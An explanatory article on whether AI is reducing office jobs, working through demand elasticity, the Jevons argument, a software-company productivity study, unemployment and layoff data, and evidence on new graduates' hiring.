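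The work that AI can't do may also belong to someone other than the people whose tasks it automates. Suppose a partner at the firm spends 20 hours a week reviewing and signing the accounts that ten accountants prepare, and AI can't take this over. In a 40-hour week, the partner can sign at most twice as many accounts, so the firm can at most double its output. If each accountant now produces ten times as much, the firm needs only two of them to do that, and the other eight lose their jobs even though the firm is growing as fast as it can. The firm could use more partners, but people usually become partners by working as accountants first.

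### What lower prices do to employment

A firm that can expand still has to find buyers. Employment rises if sales grow faster than output per worker, and falls if they grow more slowly:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = growth in sales ÷ growth in output per worker

Economists use the price elasticity of demand, *e*, to measure how strongly customers respond to price changes. When *e* is 1, a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by about 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies sales by 2ᵉ. So if output per worker doubles and firms pass the whole saving on to customers, employment changes by a factor of 2ᵉ ÷ 2, or 2^(*e* − 1).

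However, firms may not be able to halve the price. If wages are half of an accounting firm's costs, doubling each accountant's output cuts the cost of producing a set of accounts by only a quarter, before counting the cost of the AI. The table shows both cases.

| Price elasticity (*e*) | Output per worker doubles, price halves | Output per worker doubles, price falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|
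| 0.5 | 29% fewer jobs | 42% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | 33% fewer jobs |
| 1.5 | 41% more jobs | 23% fewer jobs |
| 2.5 | 183% more jobs | 3% more jobs |

If the price falls by only a quarter, *e* must be above about 2.4 for employment to grow. If firms keep the whole saving as profit, the price doesn't change, customers buy no more than before, and half the jobs are lost.

The elasticity of demand probably varies a lot within a single profession. In accounting, for example, a company needs one set of annual accounts however cheap they become, so demand for them is probably inelastic. But many small businesses have never paid anyone to analyze which of their products make money, and they might if it cost a tenth as much. Customers who save money on accounting will also spend it on something else, which creates jobs, although not necessarily for accountants.

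### The Jevons argument and where it stops

The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheap steam power had many new uses. Lichtenberg credits Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo with recently making the idea popular again. The office-work version of the idea replaces coal with hours of human labor. If AI reduces the hours each contract takes, people may order so many more that lawyers end up busier than before.

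The Jevons paradox is the case in the table where *e* is high and the price falls far enough, so it is a possible outcome and not a law. People who cite it in support of office jobs are predicting how customers will behave.

The comparison with coal also has a limit, because a more efficient steam engine still needs some coal, but AI could eventually do the last tasks in a job as well. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and prices fall in proportion to the labor needed, employment is about three times its old level when AI does 90% of the work, ten times at 99%, and zero at 100%. No real profession would grow tenfold, because customers would run out of uses for its work, but the example shows that employment could rise for years and then fall abruptly. A growing number of software engineers is therefore weak evidence that their jobs will be safe once AI can also decide what to build.

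As of July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no occupation in the US Labor Department's task database for which people used Claude for every task. He also found that people with more expertise in a subject succeeded more often with Claude and recovered better when it made a mistake. This is more consistent with AI making experts more productive than with AI making them unnecessary, though the finding covers only how people already use one company's AI.

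### Coordination and judgment

The *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor called Suleyman's February forecast "profoundly incorrect yet also quite useful" in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (The Straits Times, 2026). Like Aaron Levie of Box, she thinks executives underestimate what other people's jobs involve. Most people do this to some degree, and they tell pollsters that AI could replace many jobs but not their own.

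Much office work doesn't happen at a computer, as O'Connor explains in *اجتماع واحد يومياً يبقي الروبوتات بعيداً* (2026), the Arabic version of the column. Lawyers go to court and project managers visit sites. In a Norwegian study she cites, meetings took up 12% of employees' working hours and 14% of firms' wage bills. Most were for planning, solving problems, sharing information and coordinating projects. The researchers compared meetings to broccoli, "widely disliked, but probably good for us anyway", and found that firms with higher revenue and pay devoted more resources to them.

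O'Connor doubts that AI agents can remove the need for this work, since it involves persuasion and argument and draws on employees' unwritten knowledge. She also expects AI to create more of it, because someone has to coordinate the extra output and decide what to do with it. The accounting firm PwC analysed a billion job advertisements and found that employers filling the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI increasingly asked for management, strategic planning and teamwork.

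The Norwegian figures weaken Suleyman's forecast, which is about tasks, less than they would weaken a forecast about jobs. If meetings take 12% of the working week, AI could do most of an office worker's tasks without attending any. Success may also lead to more meetings, rather than the reverse, since large, profitable firms have more people to coordinate. Her point about coordination is stronger, because if meetings have to increase along with output, they will expand to fill the week.

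The best reply is that many meetings exist only because a firm has divided the work among many people. If one person and a set of AI agents can prepare a budget that used to need six departments, most of the meetings about it disappear along with the departments. Firms are also trying to capture what employees know. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that let AI collect what they say, including in meetings and on Slack. An AI with access to three years of discussion may be able to give a better explanation of why a client left than a new manager could.

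This reply works for information but less well for conflicts of interest. When sales wants a lower price and finance refuses, a complete transcript doesn't settle the dispute, because someone with authority has to choose and take the blame. But a firm may need only a few people for that. O'Connor's argument therefore gives good reason to expect some office jobs to survive, but less reason to expect as many as there are now.

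### What happened to software output

The best evidence of what happens when AI does most of a task comes from software. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026 and measured their output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

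The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer made 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

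Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, small enough that chance could explain them, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it.

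The gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not measure how much the added code was worth.

Code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product, became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this largely by using AI for review too. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is an early example of the limit to the Jevons argument, because AI soon took over part of the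 work it had left to people.

The company does not appear to have used the productivity gain to shrink its engineering team. If total output grew 3.1 times and output per active developer grew 2.09 times, about one and a half times as many people were contributing code by the end. Some of them may have been managers who began to program with AI, so the increase is not a count of new jobs.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). In the interview with Lorica, Neil Thompson discussed this gap as a "productivity bottleneck". A program needs testing, design and approval before anyone can use it, and those steps had not sped up nearly as much.

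The estimated effect on jobs depends heavily on how output is measured. If output per worker is 2.8 times as high and prices fall to match, a demand elasticity of 0.5 implies 40% fewer jobs and an elasticity of 1.5 implies 67% more. If output per worker is only 1.3 times as high, the figures are 12% fewer and 14% more. An executive who plans staffing around a large increase in new code will therefore probably overestimate the effect on jobs, whether they rise or fall. The download figures are also a reason for optimists to be cautious, since users did not take up new software as fast as developers could write it. However, downloads are a poor guide to the programs that companies write for their own use, which are the projects Aaron Levie expects to multiply.

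### Unemployment in exposed occupations

If AI were already replacing office workers in large numbers, unemployment should have risen faster in the occupations where people use it most. McCrory tested this in July 2026 with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs, and found that conditions had not worsened for the first group relative to the second, Lichtenberg reports. This comparison is more informative than the national unemployment rate because a recession or a rise in interest rates would affect both groups to some extent.

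The rest of the job market looked healthy too. There were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the share of people of prime working age who had jobs was near its highest level in decades. McCrory predicted that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. That forecast period ends in July 2027, a few weeks before Suleyman's.

The comparison has serious limitations. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job belongs to neither group. A junior analyst who now works in a café counts as employed. The comparison can also miss small effects, since Anthropic estimates that a gap has to reach about one percentage point to be detectable. If the exposed group had 40 million workers, 400,000 could become unemployed before the difference was clear.

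McCrory's result is still hard to reconcile with large-scale replacement of experienced staff by the middle of 2026. It also makes the faster versions of Amodei's forecast unlikely, though it doesn't refute the forecast itself, which runs to 2030.

### Counting layoffs

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. It counted about 1.2 million cuts in 2025, of which employers attributed about 55,000, or fewer than 5%, to AI. The count has no comparison group and relies on employers to report their reasons honestly. It also misses most layoffs, since employers lay off roughly 18 million people a year, usually without announcing it.

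Workers report a much higher figure. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That share of the 163 million Americans with jobs would be nearly 5 million people, although with sampling error alone the number could be anywhere from about 3 million to 6.5 million.

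The different periods the two figures cover can't explain a gap this large. Small employers rarely issue press releases, and a worker may blame AI for a dismissal that had another cause. About 9% of respondents said AI had helped them get a promotion, and 6% said they had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI, so by their own account more had gained than lost. Neither Challenger nor YouGov can count people employers would have hired if not for AI.

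### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

Those missing hires need not show up in the unemployment rate. When the job market is steady, the rate depends on two monthly flows:

unemployment rate ≈ *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Here *s* is the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find work. If *s* is 1% and *f* is 24%, unemployment is 4%. Suppose employers hire less but also dismiss fewer people, and employees who see few openings stop quitting. If both shares fall by a quarter, to 0.75% and 18%, unemployment is still 4%.

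People with jobs may hardly notice the change, but the average job search lengthens from about four months to five and a half. This hurts graduates most, because they all look for work at once and have no job to stay in while they search.

The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work, even if no more people have jobs. It fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, but the labor force shrank by a million. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number with jobs hardly changed.

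The opposite mistake, linking rising unemployment to AI, was common a year earlier. The Washington Examiner's *Rising unemployment puts threat of AI competition in stark relief* (2026) made that link in its headline, citing an unemployment rate that the government first estimated at 4.6% for November 2025. Over the following year, AI improved a great deal and the unemployment rate fell.

### The missing office jobs

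The best-known estimate of missing hires comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Their November 2026 report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have had 33.4 million if growth had continued along its 2005–19 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) put the shortfall at 1.5 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs.

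The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place". This matches the start of the sequence Amodei fears, but the scale is still far below his forecast. The shortfall is 4.5% of the expected total, counting workers at every level.

(The report also uses a much narrower definition of office work than Anthropic, which counts about 100 million knowledge workers, so the 1.5 million can't be set directly against the 22 million lost jobs in Anthropic's extreme scenario.)

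The trend line, which is used in place of a comparison group, is the weak point. Small changes to its slope make a large difference after seven years. The gap disappears if, even without AI, annual white-collar employment growth would have been about 0.65 percentage points lower than before the pandemic, for example because more people were retiring.

The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The end of the boom explains the fall better than it explains the gap, because a company that hired 100 people too many in 2021 can let them go and return to its old path, but this alone doesn't put it below that path. Employers might have cut too deeply, or interest rates might have kept them from growing again. AI is another plausible cause, but the totals can't show how much of the gap it explains.

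The figures on job advertisements come closer to isolating AI's effect, because they compare industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole was almost unchanged. These declines are relative, so if 20% of an industry's postings were normally entry-level, an 8% drop would bring that to 18.4%. The average also includes the boom years, when employers were unusually willing to hire beginners.

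Both organizations have an interest in the subject. According to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. A retraining program looks more necessary if AI is taking jobs, and AI companies may prefer to present training as the solution. These interests are reasons to check how the result changes with a different trend line, though they don't make the employment count wrong.

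### Young workers and new graduates

Studies of young workers provide the strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used payroll records to track young people in occupations with different exposure to AI. Its first version, from August 2025, reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) explains that employers were hiring fewer of these young people, not firing more.

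The Stanford researchers also allowed for changes that affected a whole firm. If high interest rates make a company cut every department equally, that doesn't affect the comparison. But rates could still distort it if companies cancel junior programming jobs first because new projects are the easiest to postpone.

Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, objects that employment of the youngest software developers began to fall in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The whole job market had peaked in the middle of that year as the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates. He is right that AI can't have started the decline, but it may have prolonged it, because a market hurt only by higher rates should have begun to recover as companies adjusted. Software development is also only one of the occupations in the study.

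A newer paper from the US Census Bureau, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), follows people by what they studied instead of by the job they hold, so it includes graduates who never find an office job, whom McCrory's comparison leaves out. Among new graduates in the most exposed fields, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure.

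According to *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026), the job market for some of these graduates, especially in computer science and related fields, was as bad as in a major recession. Computer science is a weak test of AI's effect because, although the field is highly exposed to AI, its graduates also depend on an industry that hired too many people during the pandemic. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill, 2026) concludes that the research strengthens the evidence for AI's role but doesn't rule out the correction in tech hiring as a cause. A similar fall among graduates in exposed subjects who rarely work for tech companies would be stronger evidence of AI's effect.

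A bad year for these graduates barely affects the national figures. If 500,000 people a year graduate in the most exposed subjects and 5% of them can't find work because of AI, that is 25,000 people, or about 0.015% of the labor force. McCrory and the Census researchers can therefore both be right.

The wider figures for graduates are mixed:

- Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% at the end of 2025, by a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate cited in JBizNews' *Master’s-Degree Job Market Sinks to 20-Year Low*. Oxford Economics had put it close to 6% that April, so it wasn't climbing steadily.
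- The share of new graduates whose first job matched their degree fell from over 25% in the class of 2022 to about 20% in the class of 2025, according to Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. It links weaker entry-level hiring since mid-2023 to the end of the post-pandemic boom.
- Among all bachelor's degree holders aged 25 and over, unemployment rose by half a percentage point in a year to 2.8% in September 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported that they made up a record quarter of unemployed Americans. They were still much less likely to be out of work than the average American, whose unemployment rate was 4.4%.
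- In 2026, 62.8% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 worked in professional, managerial, business or financial occupations, by the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The figure for graduates of all ages was 64.6%. Those who had jobs were therefore about as likely as older graduates to have this kind, although the professional group includes nurses and teachers as well as lawyers.

None of these figures is close to a loss of half of entry-level office jobs. They do suggest that beginners have fared worse than experienced workers, the part of Amodei's forecast with the most support so far.

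### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Rival explanations for the job losses imply different patterns, so they can in principle be told apart. If over-hiring is the main cause, the companies that grew most in 2021 and 2022 should have cut back most, whether or not they use AI. If interest rates are the cause, industries that depend on borrowing should cut back in every kind of job, and hiring should recover when borrowing gets cheaper. If AI is the cause, the losses should be largest in work that AI does well, at employers that use it heavily, and should grow as the models improve.

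The evidence on exposed occupations and degree subjects is consistent with AI causing the shortfall in white-collar jobs, but over-hiring and interest rates fit the early timing better. The shortfall had started to build by 2023, when AI models could complete very little office work alone, so AI doing people's jobs can't explain much of the early losses.

Researchers have suggested causes other than AI. A May 2026 London School of Economics study found remote work to be a "better predictor" than AI of the decline in entry-level hiring, according to IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds*. This is plausible because beginners learn a lot by sitting near people who know the job. But many of the jobs people can do from home are also the ones AI can do best, so the two effects are hard to separate. Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues blamed a glut of graduates and a shift to leaner staffing, as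 well as AI, in *No Country for Young Grads* (2025). A September report found that AI was not the main cause of graduate unemployment, according to Hale's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (2026).

Employers' expectations of AI could have reduced hiring before AI could do the work. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, argues in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon, so they see no reason to train a graduate now. If he is right, forecasts like Amodei's may have kept some young people from getting a job, even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. His argument would also help explain how hiring could weaken in 2023, long before AI could complete most professional work.

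Employers have expected AI to reduce jobs much faster than it has. About a year before December 2026, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the next survey, only 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). The two surveys may have had different respondents, and a manager can't easily tell how many staff the company would have had without AI. But if many employers hired fewer graduates because of what they expected AI to do, some of those jobs could return when employers find that the work still needs people.
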